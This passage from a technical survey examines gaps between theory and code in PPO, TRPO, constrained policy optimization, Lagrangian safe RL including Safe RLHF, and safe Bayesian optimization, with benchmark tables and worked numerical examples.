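Engstrom and colleagues first tested all 16 on/off combinations of value clipping, reward scaling, initialization and annealing. Testing every combination of all nine changes would have required too much computation. They trained a simulated humanoid and a simulated walker with each of the 16 combinations, using five random seeds and a grid of learning rates, and compared the final rewards at each combination's best learning rate. Reward scaling, initialization and annealing each made a large difference, and the highest rewards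 required all three.

Their second experiment separates the effect of the step rule from that of the code-level optimizations. It compares PPO and TRPO, each with and without those optimizations, and adds a version of PPO that has the optimizations but no ratio clipping. Each figure is the final reward averaged over at least 80 trained agents.

| Version | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
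| PPO with code-level optimizations | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with them | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with them but without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On the hopper, the optimizations raised PPO's reward by 17% and TRPO's by 21%, while switching between PPO and TRPO changed the reward by less than 5%. Researchers usually compare PPO with the optimizations to TRPO without them. PPO leads that comparison by 470 points on the hopper, but adding the optimizations to TRPO closes 423 points of the gap. On the humanoid, TRPO with the optimizations overtakes PPO, while on the walker, adding them closes only about half of the gap.

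Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the optimizations explain most of PPO's advantage over TRPO, which fits the results for the hopper and humanoid better than those for the walker. They also conclude that the choice of algorithm does not seem to matter much once the optimizations are the same. This is too strong for the humanoid, where TRPO leads by 224 points and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (979 to 1,083 for TRPO, 785 to 827 for PPO). But the comparison may favour TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of optimizations and let its KL limit change during training, whereas PPO kept the standard set.

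### Measuring the trust region

Engstrom and colleagues also measured the ratios and the KL divergence between successive policies while training on the humanoid task. The largest ratio in each batch repeatedly exceeded PPO's limit, with or without the code-level optimizations. Yet the average KL divergence stayed below 0.07, the limit they had set for TRPO. Results on fresh data were similar.

These two findings are compatible because one concerns a maximum and the other an average. Suppose that at one state in a batch of 2,048, one action's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the only other action's falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The ratio for the first action is 4, and the KL divergence at that state is 0.23, which adds only about 0.0001 to the batch average. As with TRPO, a small average divergence does not restore the guarantee.

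Other groups found similar violations of the ratio limit. Wang, He and colleagues found maximum ratios above 4 on all their control tasks, and on three of them more than 30% of ratios were out of range. Sun, Kurin and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with ε set to 0.1, which should keep ratios between 0.9 and 1.1, but they recorded ratios from 0.007 to 4.48. More epochs per batch made the range wider.

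Nothing in PPO's design limits the average KL divergence, so something else must explain its good behaviour on the humanoid. The code-level optimizations are part of the explanation. With the same clipped objective, the divergence rose throughout training without them, but peaked about halfway and then fell when they were used. Tuning probably also helped, because the agents used the best settings from a search, and settings that let the policy change too much would probably have earned low rewards and been rejected.

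PPO stayed close to its previous policy in the humanoid results, but that closeness depends on tuning and can disappear on a new task. *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports KL divergences between 0.03 and 0.37 for PPO and a closely related variant, with 40% to 64% of ratios outside the clipping range. On the same problem, TRPO's KL divergence stayed between 0.004 and 0.009, under its limit of 0.01.

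### Does clipping matter?

Experiments that remove clipping have given conflicting results. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared several objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74, and the version with neither scored −0.39, partly because of a very low score on one robot. Wang, He and colleagues, who call clipping "critical and indispensable", found that training failed on every task when they removed clipping or widened the range to ε = 0.6.

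But in the table above, PPO without clipping matches standard PPO on the humanoid. It does somewhat worse on the hopper and about 13% worse on the walker. On all three robots, its average is higher than that of PPO with clipping but no code-level optimizations.

The learning rate probably explains much of this conflict. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the unclipped version separately, and its best policy learning rates were five to seven and a half times smaller than those for standard PPO. The tuned version also used gradient clipping, which their standard PPO runs did not. In the 2017 comparison, the search covered only the clipping and penalty settings, and Wang, He and colleagues list a single learning rate for all their control tasks. Removing clipping without also reducing the step size would probably fail. If so, clipping is useful because it allows larger steps before training breaks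 down, but that is a much weaker property than a limit on how far the policy moves.

Andrychowicz and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour of clipping. They trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots, varying over 50 design choices. When they compared objectives, they also varied the learning rate and the number of epochs. PPO's clipped objective came first on four robots and was among the best on the fifth. The basic policy gradient method did worse on all five, which they attribute to its inability to handle data from an older policy.

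In this comparison, a single setting controlled the number of passes over the data for both the policy and the value network, so the basic method could not train its value network for longer without also reusing old data for its policy. Wang, Zhang and Gao later set the number of passes separately for each, and the basic method then matched or beat PPO. The clipped objective's lead may therefore have come partly from better value estimates.

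The large study's results also differ from those of Engstrom and colleagues on which code-level changes matter. Value clipping reduced performance at every threshold. Annealing helped only slightly, except on the four-legged robot, where it raised scores by 15%. Observation normalization was crucial on every robot except the hopper. Starting the policy network with much smaller weights in its last layer, a detail that papers rarely mention, had one of the largest effects, improving performance on the humanoid by 66%. With these smaller weights, the initial policy behaves almost the same way at every state.

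Adding a KL penalty or limit on top of clipping brought no clear benefit, except on one robot. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that clipping already enforces the trust region, which makes the extra term redundant. The ratios that other groups measured make this explanation doubtful. A well-chosen learning rate and starting policy could also have made the extra term redundant.

### When the network stops distinguishing states

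Clipping treats each sample separately, which works best if an update at one state has little effect on the policy at others. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when updates do affect the policy at other states. They examined the policy network's *features*, the outputs of its last hidden layer, from which it computes the action probabilities. Varied features let the network tell states apart. During PPO training the features often became less varied, and in bad cases most of the neurons stopped responding to the input.

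A small example, based on theirs, shows why this defeats clipping. Suppose only one neuron still works, and its output is five times as large at state Y as at state X. At both states, the policy initially picks each of two actions half the time, and the first action has a positive advantage. The sample from X raises that action's probability at X until it reaches 0.6, where clipping stops it. By then, the shared parameters have raised the probability at Y to 0.88, a ratio of almost 1.8. Clipping removed the gradient from Y's own sample long before then, but the sample from X kept raising the probability at Y.

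The agents' performance eventually collapsed on three of six Atari games and three of four simulated robots. It collapsed sooner with more epochs per batch. Around the collapse, probability ratios fell far below the lower clipping limit, and the agents came to choose actions almost at random, regardless of state. They could not recover because the networks had also lost much of their ability to learn. A trust region is supposed to prevent such sudden changes in the policy.

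The link between poor features and extreme ratios was clear only near the collapse. When the features were healthy, the correlation was not significant, so this mechanism does not explain the large ratios that other groups saw in successful training runs. Moalla and colleagues then added a penalty on changes in the inputs to the last hidden layer. This prevented the collapse on two Atari games and reduced the excess ratios, but it comes with no guarantee.

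### Tighter limits and new proofs

Wang, He and colleagues modified PPO to try to keep each new policy close to the old one. Their version checks the KL divergence at each sampled state instead of the probability ratio. If the divergence is too large and the sample's objective has improved, it adds a penalty that pulls the policy back. Over ten runs per task, average rewards late in training were about 15% higher than PPO's on the hopper and 25% higher on the walker, but slightly lower on the swimmer.

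They also proved that optimizing their objective never makes the policy worse, provided that it uses the largest KL divergence over all states and the penalty coefficient from the 2015 theorem, which was 39,600 in the earlier example. On the control tasks, their program used a coefficient of 5 and checked only sampled states. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the program, much as the 2015 guarantee didn't apply to TRPO.

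Sun, Kurin and colleagues removed clipping and instead stopped reusing a batch once the ratios differed from 1 by more than 0.25 on average. Their method did better than PPO and TRPO on several of the harder robots. They justify it with a new improvement bound based on the average deviation, which a program can estimate, unlike a maximum over all states.

Their bound cannot guarantee an improvement at any realistic discount factor. If ξ is the largest absolute advantage, the predicted gain is at most ξ times the average deviation, while the penalty is ξγ/(1 − γ) times the same deviation. The penalty is at least as large as the gain whenever γ is one half or more, so the bound is then highest when the policy does not change. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is at least 99 times as large as the gain. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (Sun, Ellis and colleagues, 2023)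 later gave a bound with the same problem. These theorems therefore do not explain why either paper's algorithm might work well.

It is also unclear whether keeping policies closer together improves results in general. Wang, Zhang and Gao found that PPO stayed within its ratio limit when it made only one pass over each batch, but scored lower than standard PPO. In *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026), TRPO kept tight control of the KL divergence and varied less between runs, yet scored below PPO on every simulated robot and took seven times as much computation. That comparison used only three seeds per robot. In the same paper, PPO's performance on one robot got worse when training continued for three or six million steps, which short runs would not show.

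A stopping rule has brought PPO's theory and code somewhat closer. OpenAI's Spinning Up library stops reusing a batch when the estimated KL divergence becomes too large. In tests by Sun, Kurin and colleagues, this version kept the ratios well bounded on the four robots for which they plotted them and scored much higher than ordinary PPO on several tasks. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) analyses an algorithm with such a rule. The analysis depends on the KL limit to keep the surrogate meaningful and to control the bias that clipping introduces, so its results do not apply to a PPO program that relies on clipping alone.

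## Constrained policy optimization: a safety limit that the benchmark showed being broken

The theorem behind TRPO and PPO concerns only expected return. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, applies the same kind of inequality to a separate cost and is meant to keep that cost within a limit for every policy during training. Two years later, Achiam helped build a benchmark for such algorithms, and CPO exceeded the limit on nearly every task.

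### Limits on expected cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process with one or more cost signals and a limit on each. With a single cost, J_C(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs under policy π, and d is the limit. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy J_C(π) ≤ d.

At the delivery robot's single fork, the long route is worth 9 and the short route 4, but the long route leads to a collision on one trip in a hundred. Suppose the safety limit is an average of 0.005 collisions per trip. A robot that always takes the long route averages 0.01, twice the limit. The best policy within the limit picks each route with probability one half. Ordinary decision problems always have a best policy that never randomizes, but under a limit of this kind the best policy is often a random mix.

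CPO limits expected cost, which allows accidents as long as the average stays low enough. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) tested CPO with a cost limit of 15 on a simulated swimming robot that was supposed to stay below a certain speed. The trained policies exceeded that speed at least once in 99.9% of episodes. Wagner and colleagues argue that positive limits suit wear and tear or battery use, but that zero is the only sensible limit for collisions with people. Ray and colleagues list alternatives to limiting expected cost, such as limiting the probability that the total cost passes a threshold, or the average cost over the worst outcomes.

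### The update that respects the limit on paper

The proof starts from an inequality for the cost of a new policy π′:

$$J_C(\pi') \le J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C\right] + \beta\sqrt{\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A_C is the advantage calculated from costs instead of rewards. The expectation uses the old policy's states and the new policy's actions, so the first two terms are a surrogate for the new cost. The last term allows for the surrogate's error. It contains the average KL divergence over the states that the old policy visits, whereas the 2015 theorem used the largest divergence at any state. This was an advance because a program can estimate an average from its data. However, ε is still the maximum, over all states, of the absolute value of the new policy's average cost advantage.

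Achiam and colleagues then put error allowances into both halves of the problem:

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[A] - \alpha\sqrt{\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[A_C] + \beta\sqrt{\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}} \le d.$$

With exact expectations and large enough coefficients, the return never falls and the cost never exceeds the limit if the first policy satisfies it. The problem always has a solution, since leaving the policy unchanged satisfies the constraint.

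The difficulty is again that the steps must be very small. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, β is about 14,000. Suppose the current policy's cost is 5 below the limit and a proposed change leaves the predicted cost the same. The constraint then allows an average KL divergence of about 0.00000013, almost 80,000 times smaller than the usual 0.01.

Worse, both coefficients depend on the new policy, which is unknown until the problem is solved. They can be set in advance to their worst-case values, but at γ = 0.99 the penalty on return then outweighs any gain the surrogate can predict, as in Sun and colleagues' later bound for PPO, so the best choice is to leave the policy unchanged.

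CPO therefore drops both allowances and adds a trust region:

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[A] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[A_C] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \delta.$$

The limit now applies to the predicted cost, with no margin for prediction error. The predicted cost is at most d and the divergence at most δ, so by the inequality above, the true cost can exceed the limit by at most β√δ (Proposition 2 of the 2017 paper). This is the vacuous bound given earlier, which permits an excess of 1,400 when δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. The paper's experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the permitted excess to about 5,600ε. In one experiment, each run lasted 15 steps and contained eight bombs that cost 1 each, so no policy could have cost more than 8. To reduce the permitted excess to 1 at γ = 0.99, δ would have to be two million times smaller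 than 0.01.

Actual overshoots can be far smaller than the bound in Proposition 2. In the two-fork task, suppose the good door opens onto a restricted hall, entering the hall costs 1, and the limit is 0.29. The old policy picks each option half the time, so its expected cost is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225. An update raises the probabilities of the long route and the good door to 0.57 each. The KL divergence is just under 0.01 and the predicted cost is 0.288, so CPO allows the step. The true cost is 0.9 × 0.57 × 0.57, or about 0.292, which exceeds the limit by about 0.002. The bound on the excess was 0.89, although no policy in this task can cost more than 0.9.

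A vacuous bound says nothing about which of these outcomes to expect, so the case for CPO rests on experiments with the program.

### What the program does

The program simplifies the relaxed problem with the same linear and quadratic approximations as TRPO:

$$\text{maximize } g^{\top}x \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^{\top}x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12 x^{\top}Hx \le \delta.$$

Here x is the change in the network's parameters, g and b are the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, c is the current estimated cost minus the limit, and H is the Fisher information matrix. The solution points in the direction H⁻¹(g − νb). The number ν sets the weight of cost relative to reward, and the program calculates it from scratch at every update. With one constraint, a formula gives ν. The conjugate gradient method approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b.

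When the current cost is well below the limit, the linear estimate may indicate that no step in the trust region could reach the limit. The constraint's Lagrange multiplier is then zero, and CPO takes an ordinary TRPO step. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, attribute much of CPO's trouble to this. The constraint has no effect until the policy is close to the limit, and by then noisy estimates of the cost advantages can easily push the policy over it. They report that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit, with large overshoots.

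Sometimes the policy is so far over the limit that, by the linear estimate, no step in the trust region would bring it back. The program then ignores reward and takes the step that lowers the estimated cost most. This *recovery step* is unnecessary under the proof's conditions, which keep every policy within the limit.

After either kind of step, a line search shrinks the proposed change until the constraints are met according to sampled estimates. As with TRPO, this check doesn't involve running the new policy, and it would accept the step in the restricted-hall example.

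Achiam and colleagues expected these approximations to cause violations, so they added a safety margin called *cost shaping*. A small neural network predicts the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 or 20, depending on the task). The program adds this probability to the cost and keeps the total under the limit. No theorem determines how large the margin should be. In their tests, the margin almost completely made up for the approximation errors, and CPO came close to respecting the limit even without it.

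One setting that is not part of the theorem had a large effect on safety. It controls how much the program relies on sampled future costs rather than a value network's predictions when it estimates cost advantages. At a setting of 1, meaning full reliance on sampled costs, the program greatly overestimated the cost gradient for the more complex robots and took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues tried three values and chose 0.5.

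With these choices, the 2017 results were good. Simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a narrow zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO followed the limit almost exactly for the simplest robot and approximately for the others. However, on all but one task, the main comparison included the safety margin in the measured cost, because CPO was controlling that combined quantity.

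### The Safety Gym results

Ray and colleagues built a harder set of tests called Safety Gym. Its 18 constrained environments combine three simulated robots, three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the robot cannot memorize a safe path. An unsafe event, such as entering a hazardous area or touching a fragile object, adds 1 to the episode's total for each step it lasts. The limit is 25 per 1,000-step episode.

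The benchmark compared CPO with two versions each of PPO and TRPO. One version ignores cost, and the other is a *Lagrangian method*, which subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, with three random seeds in each, scaled so that the version of PPO that ignores cost scores 1. "Violation" is the excess over the limit at the end of training, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step over the whole of training.

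| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

If PPO's cost on some task were 125, a violation score of 0.593 would mean a cost of about 84, against the limit of 25. CPO still removed about half of the excess cost that TRPO had without a limit. It did worst on the four-legged robot, where its score of 1.065 was slightly worse than that of PPO with no limit. CPO's higher return doesn't make it better, because some of that return came from breaking the limit.

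The Lagrangian versions also had much lower cost rates, so they caused fewer unsafe events during training as well as at the end. This reverses the 2017 result, in which CPO controlled cost better than a Lagrangian method did.

Several features of the experiment weaken the case against CPO. Ray and colleagues left out cost shaping, the safety margin that had made up for most of CPO's errors in 2017. They tuned each type of algorithm by hand and warn that the results may not show any of them at its best. The benchmark also limits the undiscounted cost of an episode, whereas the theorem concerns discounted cost. The theorem also assumes that the initial policy meets the limit, which an untrained network may not do. But the Lagrangian methods had no safety margin either, and one of the benchmark's designers was CPO's lead author, who had good reason to run CPO properly.

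The benchmark shows the violations more clearly than their cause. Ray and colleagues write that approximation errors appear to prevent CPO from satisfying the limits, but they inferred this from the results. They did not test it by removing one approximation at a time, the way Engstrom and colleagues tested the code-level optimizations in PPO.

The Lagrangian version of TRPO has the same surrogate, average KL limit, truncated solver and line search as CPO, yet it stayed close to the cost limit. These approximations alone are therefore not enough to explain CPO's failure. A more likely explanation is that the two methods respond to them differently. If the estimates consistently understate how much a step raises the cost, CPO repeats the mistake at every update, because it recalculates its weight on cost from scratch each time. A Lagrangian penalty keeps growing while the measured cost is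 above the limit, until it is large enough to compensate for the error, whatever the source. Achiam and colleagues had presented the fresh calculation as an advantage, since it would enforce the constraint exactly at each update.

None of this contradicts Proposition 2. The bound allows such large violations that no result on this benchmark could have contradicted it.

### Lagrangian methods and the last policy

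Lagrangian methods have a gap of their own between theory and practice. The program trains the policy to maximize return minus λ times cost, where λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. After each batch of data it updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr),$$

where η is a learning rate. The multiplier rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

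At the delivery robot's fork, the long route is worth 5 more than the short one but has an expected cost of 0.01, so the two are equally good when λ = 500. The best policy always takes the long route when λ is below 500, which incurs twice the permitted cost, and always takes the short route when λ is above 500, which incurs none. If the program finds the best policy for each λ, training switches back and forth between these two policies and spends half its updates on each. The cost averaged over these updates equals the limit, but training never settles on the policy that takes each route half the time.

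The theory for such methods often concerns this average. Each update raises λ by at least η times the excess cost, so after K updates the average excess is at most the final λ divided by ηK. This bound shrinks toward zero as long as λ stays bounded, but one policy's undershoot can cancel another's overshoot. To benefit from the guarantee, a user would have to store every policy from training and pick one at random for each trip. In practice people deploy the last network, which in this example has an even chance of incurring twice the permitted cost.

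Other results cover the policy at convergence, which helps only if training converges. Real networks change gradually, so their swings are less extreme than the robot's, but they still occur. In the 2017 experiments, the Lagrangian method kept a simulated four-legged robot roughly within its limit until about the 350th update. The robot then learned to run, and its cost rose too quickly for the multiplier to adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept the simplest robot within its limit, but could greatly reduce its return.

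*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) suggests two reasons for the swings. As soon as the policy is within the limit, the multiplier starts to fall, so reward dominates the updates and the policy exceeds the limit again. The value networks may also have learned mostly from unsafe behaviour, which makes their predictions unreliable once the policy becomes safe.

Their measurements show how often the final network breaks the limit. They trained several Lagrangian methods on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, using five seeds, and ran each final network for 100 episodes. One popular method had an average cost above the limit on four of the eight tasks, and another on three. On a running task, the first method's average cost was 195, with a standard deviation of 389. If the cost is at most 1 per step over 1,000 steps, these figures mean that about a fifth of the episodes were unsafe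 at almost every step and the rest had almost no cost, which is what one failed training run out of five would produce. Versions that adjust the multiplier with a control-engineering rule designed to damp the swings still exceeded the limit on two or three tasks.

Some theorists have proved *last-iterate* guarantees, which apply to the final policy. In 2023, Ding and colleagues proved one for a method that adds a small bonus for randomness and a small penalty on the multiplier. With such a bonus, the robot's best policy changes smoothly from one route to the other as λ passes 500, so training can settle on a mix. The bonus also moves the solution slightly away from the original solution. Such results mostly concern problems with finitely many states, or networks much simpler than those in use, so they don't yet cover the programs that Liu and colleagues tested.

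The same gap affects language models. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a Lagrangian version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. People judge separately which answers are more helpful and which are more harmful. One network learns to predict the helpfulness judgments and supplies the reward, and another learns to predict the harmfulness judgments and supplies the cost. Training maximizes the expected reward subject to a limit on the expected cost, using a Lagrange multiplier that changes during training.

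Even if training meets this limit exactly, the limit applies only to the average score across answers. With a limit of 0, ninety-nine harmless answers that score −1 can offset one dangerous answer that scores +50. The score is also a network's prediction of harm and may be wrong for unusual requests. Developers deploy only the final model, so a guarantee about the average of all the models from training would not apply to it.

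### Trust regions that contain only safe policies

Milosevic and colleagues tried to repair CPO by changing the measure of distance between policies. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, adds a term to the KL divergence that depends on the margin between a policy's expected cost and the limit. In one version, moving from a margin of m to a margin of m′ adds

$$\frac{m}{m'} - 1 - \ln\frac{m}{m'},$$

multiplied by an adjustable weight. The term grows without bound as the new margin approaches zero, so a policy at the limit is infinitely far away and the trust region contains only safe policies. With a weight of 1 and a trust region of 0.01, an update can use up at most about 13% of the remaining margin. Unlike CPO's constraint, this term has some effect at every distance from the limit.

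C-TRPO is guaranteed never to break the limit only if it solves this problem exactly and starts from a safe policy. Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge that it can't solve the problem exactly, because the new term depends on the expected cost of a policy that hasn't been run. It uses the cost surrogate instead, along with TRPO's linear and quadratic approximations. Errors can then push the policy over the limit, where the new distance is undefined. *CSPO* (2026) describes how C-TRPO responds with a recovery step that minimizes cost within an ordinary KL trust region, much as CPO does. In experiments, Milosevic and colleagues found smaller violations than with common alternatives, but the violations did not disappear.

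Another repair uses a large fixed penalty to avoid the theorem's unknown constants. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) prove that their penalized problem has the same solution as the constrained one if the penalty factor is at least as large as the ideal Lagrange multiplier. Nobody knows that multiplier in advance. They set the factor to 20 in their experiments, but the delivery robot would need 500. The paper reports frequent violations on navigation tasks from the successor to Safety Gym and attributes them to a low value of another setting that trades safety for reward.

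### Measuring the approximation errors

Wagner and colleagues aim for a cost of zero, and show that CPO can get stuck when the limit is that strict. Suppose a robot can enter a room where one action earns a reward and another does damage, and at first it sometimes picks the damaging one. CPO lowers the cost partly by making the robot enter the room less often. Wagner and colleagues prove that the probability of entering never rises again, even though the robot could safely enter if it always picked the harmless action.

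SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region. The main experiments set this share at 75%, which leaves some of each step for improving the reward. With exact updates and finitely many states, the cost of successive policies provably converges to the lowest possible value, and the return to the highest compatible with that cost. This last-iterate guarantee applies to the policies themselves, not to their average.

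The program mixes two TRPO steps, one for reward and one for cost. A second theorem guarantees that a small enough step in the combined direction lowers the cost, and also raises the return if the two aims don't conflict. The theorem assumes exact gradients, but the program estimates them from samples. Line search checks the step only against those samples, so passing the check doesn't establish that the step is small enough for the guarantee to hold.

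Unusually, Wagner and colleagues measured some of their approximation errors. They compared the changes predicted by the linear and quadratic formulas with the actual changes in the surrogates and the KL divergence, computed on the same data. The cost predictions were accurate. The formulas underestimated the gain in reward and overestimated the KL divergence, so both errors were on the cautious side.

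This is good evidence that simplifying the optimization problem did little harm. But the comparison used the surrogate cost instead of the true cost, and tested the predictions on the same samples that had produced them. It therefore could not detect an unrepresentative sample or a surrogate that no longer matched the true cost.

The measurements are also relevant to Ray and colleagues' explanation for CPO's violations. CPO uses the same linear approximation of cost, so if the result also holds for CPO, that approximation is probably not the main cause. Noise in the estimates is a more plausible one. Wagner and colleagues point to both noise and the rarity of cost signals. In the navigation tasks, a robot incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so the data contain almost no information about near misses.

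They also describe departures from their theory during training. On one task, policies that had reached almost zero cost became unsafe again for a while before recovering. They credit the recovery to "the guarantees of our approach", but those guarantees assume exact gradients or finitely many states, and the program has neither, so the recovery is an experimental result.

### Newer benchmark runs

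CPO still exceeds its limit in recent experiments. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 comparison, its average cost was above the limit of 25 on six of eight tasks, ranging from 30 to 61 on those six. Liu and colleagues caution that CPO may need more training than the one to three million steps they allowed, and Ray and colleagues had trained their simpler robots for ten million. Short training is a fair defence of CPO's final policies, but a weaker one for an algorithm meant to respect the limit throughout training. An unsafe starting policy could again be partly responsible for the violations during training.

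Wagner and colleagues trained for 20 million steps with a cost limit of zero. CPO reached an average cost of zero on only one of seven tasks. On the other six, its cost ranged from 0.016 to 13 per episode. It was too cautious to be useful on most tasks, with a negative return on five of the seven.

SB-TRPO had a positive return on all seven tasks, but its average cost was higher than CPO's on six. On the two hardest navigation tasks, about a third of its episodes contained at least one violation. C-TRPO averaged a cost of 8 to 9 on the four pushing and goal-reaching tasks. C-TRPO's theory doesn't cover this test, because with a limit of zero and no negative costs, no policy has any margin below the limit for the new distance to preserve.

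Liu and colleagues' method did best in their comparison, and both versions kept average costs below 25 on all eight tasks. During training, the method samples small random changes to the agent's action and searches for one that a cost network predicts will be safer. It then pulls the policy toward that action, using a second multiplier that never decreases. The supporting lemmas apply to an ideal version with access to the true costs. The implementation instead uses a learned cost network with a correction that Liu and colleagues call a heuristic, so the evidence that it stays under the limit is purely experimental.

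## Safe Bayesian optimization: a convenient constant in place of the proved one

An engineer tuning a drone's flight controller needs a stronger guarantee than CPO's limit on average cost, because one bad setting can crash the drone. *SafeOpt*, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is meant to avoid every unsafe setting with high probability. Its proof requires error bars of a certain width, but most programs use narrower ones.

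In each tuning trial, the engineer chooses values for a few parameters, runs the machine and gets a noisy score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, tuned six parameters of an electric motor, where each trial can take several minutes and wears the hardware. *Bayesian optimization* reduces the number of trials by fitting a statistical model to past scores and using it to pick the next setting. However, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, point out that the most informative settings are usually far from the original one, so the standard method often tests unstable controllers early.

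This is a simplified form of reinforcement learning. A setting corresponds to a policy, and its score to the policy's return. The program makes one decision per trial, so it doesn't have to work out how an early action affects later states. The exploration problem remains, because the program learns how good a setting is by trying it, and trying it may do damage.

### Predictions with error bars

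SafeOpt's model is a *Gaussian process*, which gives a prediction and an error bar for every untried setting. It treats the scores at different settings as random quantities with a joint bell-curve distribution. A function called the *kernel* says how strongly the scores at two settings are correlated. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

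which is 1 for identical settings and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The *length scale* ℓ determines how quickly it falls.

After some trials, the prediction μ and the error bar σ at a new setting x are

$$\mu(x) = k_x^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_x.$$

Here y lists the measured scores, K contains the kernel values between the tried settings, k_x contains the kernel values between x and the tried settings, and λ is the assumed variance of the noise. With a single noise-free measurement y at a setting whose correlation with x is ρ, the formulas reduce to μ = ρy and σ = √(1 − ρ²).

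The formula for σ uses only the locations of the trials, not the measured scores, so a surprising score changes the predictions without widening the error bars. Information about how abruptly the true function can change must therefore come from another source.

SafeOpt multiplies σ by a number β and treats μ ± βσ as the range of possible scores. It approves a setting only if the lower end, μ − βσ, is at or above the safety threshold. It then tries the approved setting with the widest range among those that might be the best or might let it approve more settings. The original version also uses a known limit on the function's slope to decide which settings to approve. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped this limit because it was one more number to tune, and their version became popular in robotics.

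The engineer has to supply at least one safe setting to start from. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), a safe but poorly performing one is often available from a simulation or from knowledge of the machine.

### The guarantee and its two ingredients

Under the guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true score lies within μ ± βσ at every setting and after every trial. When this holds, every approved setting is safe. The user chooses δ, for example 0.01.

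The first ingredient is a large enough β. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* uses a formula that a program can evaluate from its data:

$$\beta = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}K\right) - 2\ln\delta}.$$

R measures the size of the noise (its standard deviation, if the noise follows a bell curve). The second term therefore allows for misleading measurements. Without noise, β equals B.

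B is the second ingredient, a known upper limit on the complexity of the true function. The theory assumes that the function belongs to the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, or RKHS. Roughly, this is the set of functions that one can build by adding bumps of the kernel's shape, with heights a₁, a₂ and so on, centred at x₁, x₂ and so on. The *RKHS norm* of such a sum is

$$\lVert f\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j a_i a_j\,k(x_i,x_j)}.$$

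A single bump of height 10 has a norm of 10. A function that changes abruptly also has a large norm, because producing the change requires tall bumps of opposite sign placed close together.

### An unsafe setting that β = 2 approves

Suppose the delivery robot has one speed-control parameter, now set to 1.0. Each trial gives a safety score, and a score below 0 is unsafe. The current setting scores 2, measurements have no noise, and the length scale is 1. The engineer knows that the norm is at most 10, so the proved β is 10.

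For a setting of 1.5, the correlation with 1.0 is 0.88, so the prediction is 1.76 and the error bar is 0.47. With β = 2, the lower limit is 1.76 − 0.94 = 0.82, and SafeOpt approves the setting. With β = 10, the lower limit is −2.94, and SafeOpt does not approve it.

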